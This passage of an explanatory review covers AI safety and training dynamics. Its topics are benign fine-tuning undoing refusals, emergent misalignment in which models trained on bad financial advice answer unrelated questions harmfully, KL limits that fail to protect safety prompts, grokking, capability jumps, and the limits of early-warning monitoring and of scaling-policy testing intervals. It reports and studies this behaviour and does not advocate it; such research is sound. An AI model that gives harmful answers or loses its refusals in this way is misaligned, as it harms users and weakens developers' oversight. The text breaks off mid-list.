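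Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) also conclude, in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, that fine-tuning displaces safety behaviour rather than erasing it. Across six models, losses on individual harmful texts before fine-tuning correlated with losses after it at 0.77 to 0.995, while correlations on other text were much lower. This is weaker evidence, because the same harmful texts can remain hard for a model to predict after it has stopped refusing to act on them.

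LoRA gives mixed protection. Guo and colleagues found that LLaMA-3.1-8B trained with LoRA had an unsafe rate of 2.4% in the 100-example test, but 44.8% with 5,000 examples. Springer and colleagues found that LoRA made LLaMA more harmful than full training did when the data was risky financial advice.

### Is emergent misalignment abrupt?

Narrow training can sometimes change far more than refusals. A model trained only to give bad financial advice may start giving harmful answers to unrelated, innocent questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that it came with a sharp transition during training, visible when the direction of the trained weights suddenly turned. If so, tests at regular checkpoints might give little warning.

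Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to reproduce this with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They alternated between training it on bad and good financial advice, and sampled 50 replies to each of eight harmless questions at checkpoints during training. The broad misbehaviour appeared and rose quickly once training on bad advice began. The internal signature, a sharp turn in the weights, was less reliable. It appeared once, near step 200 of the first phase, but didn't coincide with the rise in misaligned replies and didn't recur in later phases.

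Most of an apparently rapid recovery from misalignment disappeared once Rao and colleagues matched the lengths of the good-advice and bad-advice answers. Before that, the good answers were much longer, and about 40 of them seemed to remove the misbehaviour, which stayed away even when training on bad advice resumed. With the lengths matched, the model could become misaligned again.

The scoring rule could also make a gradual change look abrupt. An AI judge rated each reply's alignment from 0 to 100, and a coherent reply counted as misaligned if it scored below 30. If the scores had a standard deviation of 5 and their average fell steadily from 40 to 20, the share below 30 would rise from about 2% to 98%, mostly while the average fell from 35 to 25.

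These results show that a fast rise in misaligned replies is poor evidence of a sudden transition, and that the proposed internal warning sign is too unreliable for monitoring. They don't rule out a sudden transition in other models or datasets.

### Why a KL limit on training prompts doesn't protect safety prompts

Developers often limit the KL divergence between a model and its starting version during fine-tuning. This limits how much the unsafe rate can change, but only on the prompts used to measure the divergence.

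Computing the Fisher matrix separately for training prompts and safety prompts shows how much the divergence can differ between them. If a direction has an eigenvalue of 0.0001 for training prompts and 100 for safety prompts, a movement of 0.05 along it gives a divergence of 0.000000125 on the training prompts and 0.125 on the safety prompts. The first would be within any practical limit, while the second allows the unsafe rate to change by up to 25 percentage points.

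A model's behaviour on its training prompts isn't independent of its behaviour on other prompts, since the same weights produce both. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found moderate to high overlap between the ways that narrow fine-tuning shifted a model's activations on training prompts and on unrelated evaluation prompts. They also tried different learning schedules, but did not find strong runs with better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. The overlap helps explain why the effects of narrow training spread, but it can't be used to convert a divergence on one set of prompts into a numerical limit on the other.

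Measurements from two models show that divergence from the starting model can't be reliably converted into a rate of unsafe replies. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B on different selections of benign instructions. Examples with the largest initial gradients narrowed the safety basin most, and within each model, versions that diverged further from the starting version gave more unsafe replies. But Qwen had an attack success rate of 5.8% at a divergence of 0.17, while LLaMA had a rate of 15.1% at 0.14.

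A developer can limit the change in the unsafe rate by including safety prompts in the sample used to measure KL divergence. KL divergence is never negative, so if safety prompts make up a share q of the sample and the average divergence is at most κ, the average on the safety prompts is at most κ/q. With κ = 0.002 and a share of 10%, the average on the safety prompts is at most 0.02, and the unsafe rate on them can change by at most 10 percentage points. With the same κ and a share of 0.1%, the average can be as high as 2, and the limit rises to 100 percentage points, which allows any change.

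## Grokking and other sudden changes during training

Training loss measures only the examples a model trains on, so it can stay flat while the model's behaviour on other inputs changes. The clearest cases come from grokking, in which test accuracy rises quickly long after training accuracy is perfect. Grokking is an improvement, but it challenges the safety-relevant assumption that a model has stopped changing once its training loss has.

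### The original experiment

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on division modulo 97. Arithmetic modulo 97 uses the numbers 0 to 96 and keeps only remainders after division by 97. For example, 1/2 is 49 because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1. The network trained on half of the 9,312 possible equations. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it had to infer the rules from the equations alone.

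The network reached nearly perfect training accuracy within 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the held-out half of the data stayed near chance until about step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to catch up. The held-out loss rose from about step 100 to step 100,000, so a developer who stopped training when it began to rise would never have seen the network generalize.

The delay depends strongly on the amount of data. On a related task, when 25–30% of the equations were used for training, removing one percentage point lengthened the median time to generalization by 40–50%. With plenty of data, training and held-out accuracy rose almost together.

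The best-known plot of the division experiment makes the change look more abrupt than it was, because its time axis is logarithmic. On an axis from 1 to 1 million steps, the stretch from 100,000 to 1 million fills a sixth of the width but contains 90% of the steps. A linear axis would show a slow rise that began about a tenth of the way through the run.

### Gradual change inside the network

Some grokking is fast even on a linear time axis. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of all pairs. In a run of 40,000 epochs (passes through the training data), test loss dropped sharply between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, after a much longer plateau.

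They then worked out how the finished network adds. It places each number on a circle, like an hour on a clock face, and turns addition into rotation:

1. The network converts inputs a and b into sines and cosines of ωa and ωb, where ω = 2πk/113. It uses five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. It multiplies and adds these to get the sine and cosine of ω(a + b), using standard trigonometric identities.
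3. It gives each possible answer c a score that adds up cos(ω(a + b − c)) over the five frequencies.

For 100 + 50, the right answer is 150 − 113 = 37. At c = 37, all five cosines are 1, so with equal weights the score is 5. At c = 38, the cosines differ and the score is about −2.0. Several frequencies are useful because a wrong answer that scores high at one frequency rarely scores high at all the others.

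Removing the key frequencies from the network's output reduced its performance to chance, while removing all other frequencies cut its test loss by 70%. This is strong evidence that the network uses this algorithm.

Nanda and colleagues used the algorithm to define two progress measures, which track a mechanism as it forms. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five key frequencies remain in its output. Excluded loss is the network's loss on the training data when those five frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network relies more on them.

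| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Stays high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops sharply | Keeps falling | Levels off |

A circuit is a part of a network that carries out a particular computation. The circuit for the general solution formed over 8,000 epochs in which training and test loss barely changed. Test loss dropped only when weight decay removed the remaining memorized answers. Right-or-wrong scoring can't explain this drop, because test loss is a continuous measure.

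### Why generalization comes late

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes the delay to competition between a memorizing circuit, which the network learns quickly, and a general one, which it learns slowly. The general circuit is more efficient, meaning it produces equally confident answers with smaller weights. Suppose the memorizing circuit needs a weight vector of length 20 and the general one needs a vector of length 10. Weight decay penalizes the squared length, so switching to the general circuit cuts the penalty by three quarters without changing any training answer.

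Memorizing more examples takes larger weights, while a general rule needs weights of the same size however many examples it covers. The theory therefore predicts a critical dataset size at which the two circuits are equally efficient. Varma and colleagues predicted that training near this size would give partial generalization, and they observed a late rise in test accuracy, to only 83%. They also predicted and observed "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalized goes back to memorizing when it continues training on too little data. Because they derived both effects before looking for them, the results support the theory better than fitting it to known curves would.

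Efficiency under weight decay can't be the whole explanation for grokking. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues produced grokking without weight decay, in networks whose weights grew during training (*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, 2023). They argue that such a network starts in a "lazy" regime, where its output is almost a linear function of its weights and its internal features barely change, so it fits the training data with its initial features and learns better ones only later. Multiplying the network's output by a large constant makes training lazier and lengthens the delay before the network generalizes. Varying this constant alone made grokking gradually disappear in the type of transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied.

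*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) explains why many networks never grok without weight decay. Once every training answer is right, a network can keep lowering its loss by scaling up all its scores. With two possible answers, raising the gap between their scores from 5 to 10 cuts the loss from 0.0067 to 0.000045 without changing any answer. The softmax then adds numbers of very different sizes. In 32-bit arithmetic, once the right answer's score is about 17 above the others, rounding removes the other scores' contributions to the sum. The computed loss becomes exactly zero, and so does the gradient for the right answer.

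They call this softmax collapse. Replacing the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows more slowly let networks grok without weight decay on the standard tasks. Removing the part of the gradient that only scales up the scores eliminated most of the delay before generalization. Their account also helps explain why the division network generalized without weight decay when trained on half the data, while the addition network needed some form of regularization when trained on 30%. With less data, memorizing is easier and softmax collapse happens sooner, sometimes before test accuracy has improved.

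These accounts are compatible, and different ones may apply to different runs. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) warns that similar learning curves can have different causes. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) describes a transformer whose accuracy curve fits the definition of grokking even though the expected general circuit never formed. A developer therefore can't identify the mechanism from the accuracy curve alone.

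### Grokking on a perfectly smooth loss

Grokking doesn't require a rough loss. Take a model with two weights whose output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and suppose the right output is always positive. Every training input is (1, 0), so w₂ has no effect on the training answers. The test inputs are (1, −s), with s spread evenly between 0.9 and 1.1. The loss is ½(w₁ − 1)² plus a weight-decay penalty of 0.0005(w₁² + w₂²). Starting from w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 10, gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 gives:

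| Step | w₂ | Loss on training data, without penalty | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.90 | 0.0000005 | 0% |
| 10,000 | 3.68 | 0.0000005 | 0% |
| 22,000 | 1.11 | 0.0000005 | 1% |
| 23,000 | 1.00 | 0.0000005 | 48% |
| 24,000 | 0.91 | 0.0000005 | 100% |

The full loss is a convex quadratic with a smoothness constant of L = 1.001, so the learning rate is far below the limit of 2/L. The descent lemma holds at all 24,000 steps. While test accuracy climbs, w₂ moves by about 0.0001 per step, a tenth of its initial speed, and the outputs on the test inputs change just as slowly. Accuracy rises quickly because many of these outputs cross zero at nearly the same time.

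Grokking also occurs in standard statistical models. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) found it in linear regression, and *To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves that it can occur in ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. The loss in ridge regression is quadratic, so it satisfies L-smoothness exactly. These cases are more informative about smoothness than the modular-arithmetic networks of Nanda and colleagues and Prieto and colleagues, because those networks use ReLU and the descent lemma doesn't apply to them.

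Grokking is compatible with L-smoothness of the training loss, and even with a small Lipschitz constant for the outputs. But it shows that unchanged training loss does not imply unchanged behaviour. Training loss depends only on the outputs for training inputs, so the weights can change a lot without changing those outputs. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) describes the mismatch between training and test loss in terms of the overall size of the weights: training loss stays low over a wide range of sizes, while test loss is low only in a narrower one.

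A developer who recorded the model's outputs on the test inputs would have seen their average rise steadily from about −9 towards zero during the plateau. A margin argument applied to those outputs would also have given a correct bound on how much any one step could change them. Both methods require the developer to have the relevant inputs or similar ones.

Ungrokking shows that the hidden change can make the network worse. Continued training on a smaller dataset can destroy the general rule, even if the network already answers every example in that dataset correctly. Similarly, if a safety-trained model were trained further on a narrow subset of its original safety examples, it might keep refusing the requests in that subset but lose the ability to refuse others.

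### Induction heads and developmental stages

Language models also go through fast changes in training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied one such change, the formation of induction heads, in 34 transformers. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. If "Mrs Dursley" has appeared in a text, the head raises the probability of "Dursley" after the next "Mrs".

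In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Over the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Olsson and colleagues measured this as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage. The difference grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4. At 0.4, the typical probability of the right token is about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50.

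Removing the heads from small models eliminated much of this ability, so the heads were a cause of it. For large models the evidence is only correlational, and about 15 checkpoints per run are too few to show precisely how fast the change was. The window makes up only 1–2% of a large model's run, but it is as long as all the training before it.

Unlike most new abilities, this one was big enough to cause a small bump in the average training loss. But the average did not show that predictions got worse wherever a text broke its own pattern, such as at the first "Mrs Potter" after several mentions of "Mrs Dursley".

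Such a change can depend on very few directions in weight space. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that three dimensions of weight space account for the emergence of an induction head in a simplified transformer. Random probes of the weights would probably miss these dimensions, just as they can miss the directions along which weight changes destroy refusals.

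Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, divided the training of a 3-million-parameter language model into stages:

| Steps | Main change |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Predicts from the current token alone |
| 900–6,500 | Learns common short phrases and uses token positions |
| 6,500–8,500 | Forms heads that attend to the previous token |
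| 8,500–17,000 | Forms induction heads |

Plateaus in the local learning coefficient marked the ends of training stages. This coefficient is lower when there are more ways to change the weights without changing the loss. The parts that would become induction heads began to connect during the second stage, before the model's outputs measurably changed.

A second transformer, trained on regression problems, is more worrying for safety. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. Hessian-based statistics didn't clearly show the boundaries between this model's training stages. A developer could therefore monitor curvature and still miss a change in how the model handles rare inputs.

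### Does large-scale pretraining show grokking?

Language models usually see most of their training text only once, so they have less opportunity to memorize it first and generalize later. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) examines ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. It reports "local" grokking, in which accuracy on a group of benchmark questions rises after the loss on a related group of training texts has leveled off, but it finds no single moment when the model generalized on all groups. Meanwhile, the model routed related texts through increasingly similar sets of experts, and this similarity correlated with benchmark results.

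The experts' routing is interesting evidence that a model can change while its loss stays flat, but the sharp rises in accuracy are less convincing. Li and colleagues grouped benchmark questions by the checkpoint at which the model began to answer them consistently, so accuracy in each group would rise around that checkpoint even if overall accuracy improved at a constant rate. They also fine-tuned every checkpoint before testing it. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that this fine-tuning makes it unclear whether pretraining alone produced the pattern.

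Muckatira and colleagues trained models of 35 to 130 million parameters and tested whether the models preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. They compared sentences whose key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text with sentences whose key phrase had not. For five kinds of grammar, accuracy on unseen phrases reached 80% between 100 and 900 steps later than accuracy on seen ones, while training loss fell smoothly. A continuous score generally improved over the same period, so the 80% threshold didn't create the effect.

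This delay is real but much milder than the one in modular division, where generalization took about a thousand times as long as memorization. The five kinds of grammar also came from a set of 67 after several rounds of filtering, which removed one eligible case that had no delay. Together, the two projects are evidence that models learn particular skills after a delay in pretraining, but they don't establish that large models go through long plateaus followed by sudden, general improvement.

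### Can internal measures give advance warning?

Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network to find the five frequencies used in their progress measures for modular addition, and they acknowledge that they could not predict when the change would happen. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers typically derive such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints.

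Simpler signals need no knowledge of the mechanism, but they also have problems. *ILDR* (2026) notes that the total size of the weights usually shifts at or after the transition, which is too late to give warning. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) presents a detector whose lead time depends on the chosen alarm threshold, and the held-out test included only five runs that grokked.

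*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) proposes a measure related to curvature, called the "commutator defect". It is the distance between the result of taking a gradient step on batch A and then on batch B, and the result of taking the two steps in the opposite order. The defect rose before generalization in 11 of 12 grokking runs on a task of translating commands into actions, and in all 15 runs on a task of tracking nested brackets.

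The rise in the defect may partly reflect memorization, however. Xu divides the distance by the product of the two gradients' lengths, but for small steps the distance grows only in proportion to one gradient's length. If both gradients shrink tenfold after memorization and the curvature stays the same, the defect rises tenfold, which is the relative increase the alarm requires. This would also fit the results at low learning rates, where the alarm comes with 90–97% of the time to generalization still left and so is little help in predicting when the change will come.

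In the most careful test of forecasting, Howe (2026, *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*) trained 30 small two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds. Heads that attend to the previous token form before induction heads do, so Howe used the appearance of these earlier heads as a warning sign. They appeared a median of 975 steps before the models could copy repeated text, or about 15% of the training time. A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well, but it gave a median warning of only 50 steps.

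Howe then fixed the forecasting rule and applied it to new runs. The predicted interval was right for 10 of 10 runs of a wider model and 9 of 10 in a different artificial language. Two further experiments broke the rule:

- In a language where attending to the previous token was useful for another reason, the alarm went off in all ten runs in which induction could not develop. Requiring early signs of copying as well removed these false alarms.
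- Halving the learning rate or the batch size made the gap between alarm and ability about 2.3 times longer. A proportional rule, which puts the ability at about 1.19 times the alarm step, worked better and was right in all five runs of a new test.

Internal measures can therefore give warning of an ability that researchers already understand, at least in small models. Howe could choose the right precursor because others had already worked out how finished induction heads function. The method also needs repeated training runs for calibration, while a frontier developer typically has only one. To measure false alarms, Howe suggests training extra models in which the ability can't form, but a developer would first have to know which ability to block.

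## Capability jumps as models grow

Howe's forecasts covered single networks during training. Developers of large models face a related problem when they train a new model with more compute, because it may do things that no smaller model could. Researchers disagree about how many of these jumps are real and how many come from the scoring method.

### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. On a graph of score against training compute, the score stays near chance up to some scale and then rises well above chance. Extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted the ability.

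One example is arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute. Scores then jumped with the 13-billion-parameter model, which took about 2 × 10²² floating-point operations to train. For LaMDA, another family of models, the jump came at 68 billion parameters and 10²³ operations.

Another case is Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models, trained with up to about 5 × 10²³ operations, did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the reason. PaLM kept the same general design but beat chance at 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, so the smaller models' failures had been poor evidence of how a larger one would do.

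The scale at which an ability appears isn't fixed, as the two arithmetic results show. Wei and colleagues note that better training data can lower that scale.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the scoring rule. According to the summary in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they found mostly smooth curves when they re-plotted results with continuous measures, but accepted that some real discontinuities might exist.

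Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Average loss per token | Exact-match rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 90% |

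The loss column assumes that p is also the probability the model gives to the right token. Raising p from 0.80 to 0.90 adds 24 percentage points to the exact-match rate, and the slightly smaller rise from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 56. Increases at lower values of p barely change the rate. At p = 0.5 the model gets about one answer in 1,000 right, so it would score zero on a 100-question test about 91% of the time.

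Everything in this example changes continuously. The exact-match rate for an n-token answer is pⁿ, where p is the per-token accuracy. Its slope is never more than n, so its Lipschitz constant is n. Longer answers make the curve steeper. If each fourfold increase in compute halved the per-token error, starting from 5%, the exact-match rate on a 100-token answer would rise from 0.6% to 8%, then 28%, then 53%.

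How much steepness exact-match scoring adds depends on whether token errors are independent. If a model got either every token in an answer right or every token wrong, the exact-match rate would equal the per-token accuracy, and the scoring rule would add no steepness. Real tasks fall somewhere between independent errors and this all-or-nothing pattern.

Wei and colleagues had already raised this concern. On six emergent tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved at small scales where the ordinary scores did not. But they considered the explanation incomplete, because jumps also appear on classification tasks, which don't require getting a long answer exactly right.

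*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, discusses whether an ability still counts as emergent if it jumps under a pass/fail score but rises steadily under a finer one. For safety, the pass/fail score is often the relevant one, since a program that breaks into a computer usually has to work from beginning to end. Developers can still use the finer score as a warning if they measure it on the right task before the pass rate rises.

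### Thresholds that survive smoother scoring

Multiple-choice tests also have a threshold, because a model gets no credit until the right option becomes its top choice. To remove it, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, rescored checkpoints from partway through training on two exam-style benchmarks, MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval. They used the probability that the model gives to the correct option, and the Brier score:

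(1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ (yᵢⱼ − ŷᵢⱼ)²

Here N is the number of questions, ŷᵢⱼ is the model's probability for option j of question i, and yᵢⱼ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. With four options, a model scores 0.75 if it gives each a probability of 0.25, and 0.12 if it gives the correct option 0.7 and the others 0.1 each.

Accuracy, correct-option probability and the Brier score all stayed near chance until the pretraining loss fell below a certain value, and all improved after that. The shape of the Brier score can't explain the flat part, because near chance the score improves by about 0.02 for each percentage point that the correct option gains, if the wrong options share the remaining probability equally. A flat average still doesn't prove that the model had learned nothing, since confident mistakes on some questions could have cancelled gains on others.

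Du and colleagues propose defining emergence by pretraining loss instead of model size, so that an ability is emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) supports this on a small scale, in models of several sizes trained to recall sequences from earlier in their input. Larger models learned to resume a sequence after fewer training examples, but all sizes learned to do so at a loss of about 0.065.

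A threshold in loss is a change of slope rather than a jump. Knowing where it is would make emergence easier to forecast, but developers have usually found it only by training models on both sides of it.

Some tasks also require a minimum model size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can't solve at a given difficulty without a certain number of layers, and presents it as a strong counterargument to Schaeffer and colleagues. The paper establishes that some abilities are impossible below a certain depth, but it is weaker evidence about the abilities in Wei and colleagues' graphs, because nobody has shown that those tasks have such a minimum and that the failing models were below it.

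### The same model size with different random seeds

Most graphs of emergence plot one training run per model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models of each size with different random seeds, which set the initial weights. In one experiment, they trained small transformers on addition and tested them on longer numbers than those in training. At a given size, the results formed two clusters, with some runs solving the task and others failing. Larger models succeeded more often.

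To check whether exact-match scoring had created the clusters, they replaced it with the largest loss on any single token of the correct answer, and the results still formed clusters. The maximum of a fixed set of Lipschitz functions is also Lipschitz, so this score can't jump unless the loss on some token jumps.

This partly reconciles the two sides. Suppose successful runs score 95% and failed ones 5%. If the share of successful runs rises with size from 10% to 50% to 90%, the average score rises from 14% to 50% to 86%. That average is smooth and predictable, but no individual run scores near 50%. Someone who trained one model at each size would probably see a jump, and someone else repeating this might see it at a different size.

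*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studies when abilities appear within each training run, using Pythia, a set of open language models, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters with ten seeds each. Abilities appeared abruptly and at random points in training, when a model learned the attention patterns that the task needs. Induction heads form in a similar way. These models are all small, and repeating a frontier training run costs too much to make the same test practical. A frontier developer normally sees the result of only one run. If 30% of runs at some size would acquire a dangerous ability, finding no such ability in one run is weak evidence that the next run of the same size will lack it.

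### Scale and weight updates are different axes

A graph of ability against scale compares separately trained models. The smoothness conditions in safe-update proofs compare one model with a slightly changed version of itself. Neither kind of smoothness implies the other.

In the seed experiments, two runs of the same size have the same number of weights, so in principle one Lipschitz constant could apply to both. But two weight vectors of equal length that point in unrelated directions are about 1.4 times that length apart. A Lipschitz bound allows change in proportion to distance, so at that range it permits almost any difference. One run can therefore have an ability that the other lacks, even if both are very smooth near their own weights.

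A smooth graph against model size doesn't help predict the effects of fine-tuning either. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning LLaMA-3.1-8B on ordinary instructions undid its refusals without changing its size, so a graph of refusals against size couldn't have predicted the result.

### Testing at intervals

Smoothness in scale matters most for rules about when to test. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required tests for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) and every three months. This rule assumed that a model that passed one test would not become dangerous before the next, or that the test would detect precursors early enough to leave a margin. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

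Wei and colleagues' graphs don't show whether a fourfold interval is short enough, because the PaLM models on either side of the Word in Context jump differed roughly tenfold in compute. The improvement could have come within one fourfold step or been spread over the whole gap.

Raw compute is also becoming a worse trigger. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, often far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Some of them advanced the frontier. A rule based on raw compute could miss large improvements that come from better methods.

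Independent evaluators make a similar assumption about progress over time. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, judged that further development after OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would carry low risk from the threats it studied, if trends held. It based this on an aggressive six-month extrapolation of its time-horizon measure, the length of tasks a model can complete. But it couldn't rule out a significant break in the trend, such as one caused by an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in compute.

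### The 2026 break in pretraining loss

OpenAI's pretraining loss did break from its trend a few months later. In November 2026 the company's chief scientist published the losses of its base models since GPT-3.5 (Pachocki, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). The losses are log-perplexities on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity is the average negative log of the probability that a model gives to each correct next token (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A loss of 0.91 means a typical probability of 0.40 for the correct token, and a loss of 0.76 means 0.47.

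In METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two joined straight lines to these losses, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the ratio ranges from about four to ten depending on the fit.

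The fitted curve is continuous but has a kink, like |x| at zero. Even a perfectly precise measurement of the slope in 2025 could not have been used to predict the slope in 2026. The loss used to fall by 0.011 every six months and now falls by 0.078, which is nearly the whole difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A developer who tested every six months would now have to test about every 26 days to keep the change in loss between tests as small as before.

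There are reasons to read the break cautiously. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) attributes it to OpenAI failing to scale up pretraining for two years, then releasing the accumulated improvements together. If so, the faster rate might not last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, which fits this explanation. Mowshowitz also passes on a concern that the graph may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, although that change came with GPT-4o, long before 2026. The graph's horizontal axis is time, and Raschka would like to see the same data plotted against training compute, which would help to distinguish a break in the scaling law from a faster increase in spending.

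Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, according to Techkoll.

### Forecasts from a trend that has bent

The break matters most to forecasts that use loss to predict when a capability will appear. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.76, a model would reach that range in five or six months at the new rate, but in about three years at the old one.

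Loss is also an incomplete guide to what a finished model can do. Anthropic's chief science officer stresses in a reply to Pachocki that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). Du and colleagues' thresholds may hold for base models, but they can't by themselves predict the abilities of models with so much later training.

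Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released over 18 months. Ivanov modelled each one's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, as a function of its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, or 52% of the rate at the open-weight frontier. If the result carries over to closed models, a developer who tested only when the loss had fallen by a set amount would miss about half of the progress.

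Loss also sometimes changes faster than measured ability. Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch index nor METR's own capability index shows a break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which affects benchmark scores but not pretraining loss.

Capability indices have also had breaks. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time that reasoning models appeared. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that this was an acceleration at OpenAI, and that Anthropic's models had a separate one in late 2025. If so, a smooth line through the best model at each date can hide a break at one developer until that developer takes the lead. Whether a break appears also depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *Have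 AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three of four measures, while a single straight line was the best fit for the fourth.

Extrapolation can also overshoot. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Real work is messier than benchmark tasks, so a steady benchmark trend may be a poor guide to performance on real work.

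Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. This would tie testing to measures that are closer to ability than compute or time. But a common limit requires comparable numbers. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. If a word has a total loss of 2, the loss per token is 2 for a model that reads it as one token and 1 for a model that reads it as two. Ivanov's comparison corrects for this, so the problem is solvable. It is harder to know what to test for at the limit, because Pachocki doesn't know which capabilities will appear between a loss of 0.70 and 0.68, and he warns that developers may not be testing for them today.

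## What breaks when smoothness fails, and checks that do not need it

If a smoothness premise is false, the guarantee that depends on it disappears, but the updated model may still be fine. There are four possible outcomes:

- Training goes well anyway. The descent lemma didn't cover the image network that Cohen and colleagues trained at a sharpness of about 200, yet its loss still fell over the run.
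- A single update does serious harm. TRPO picks its steps using local approximations, and without a final check it sometimes took steps that ruined the policy.
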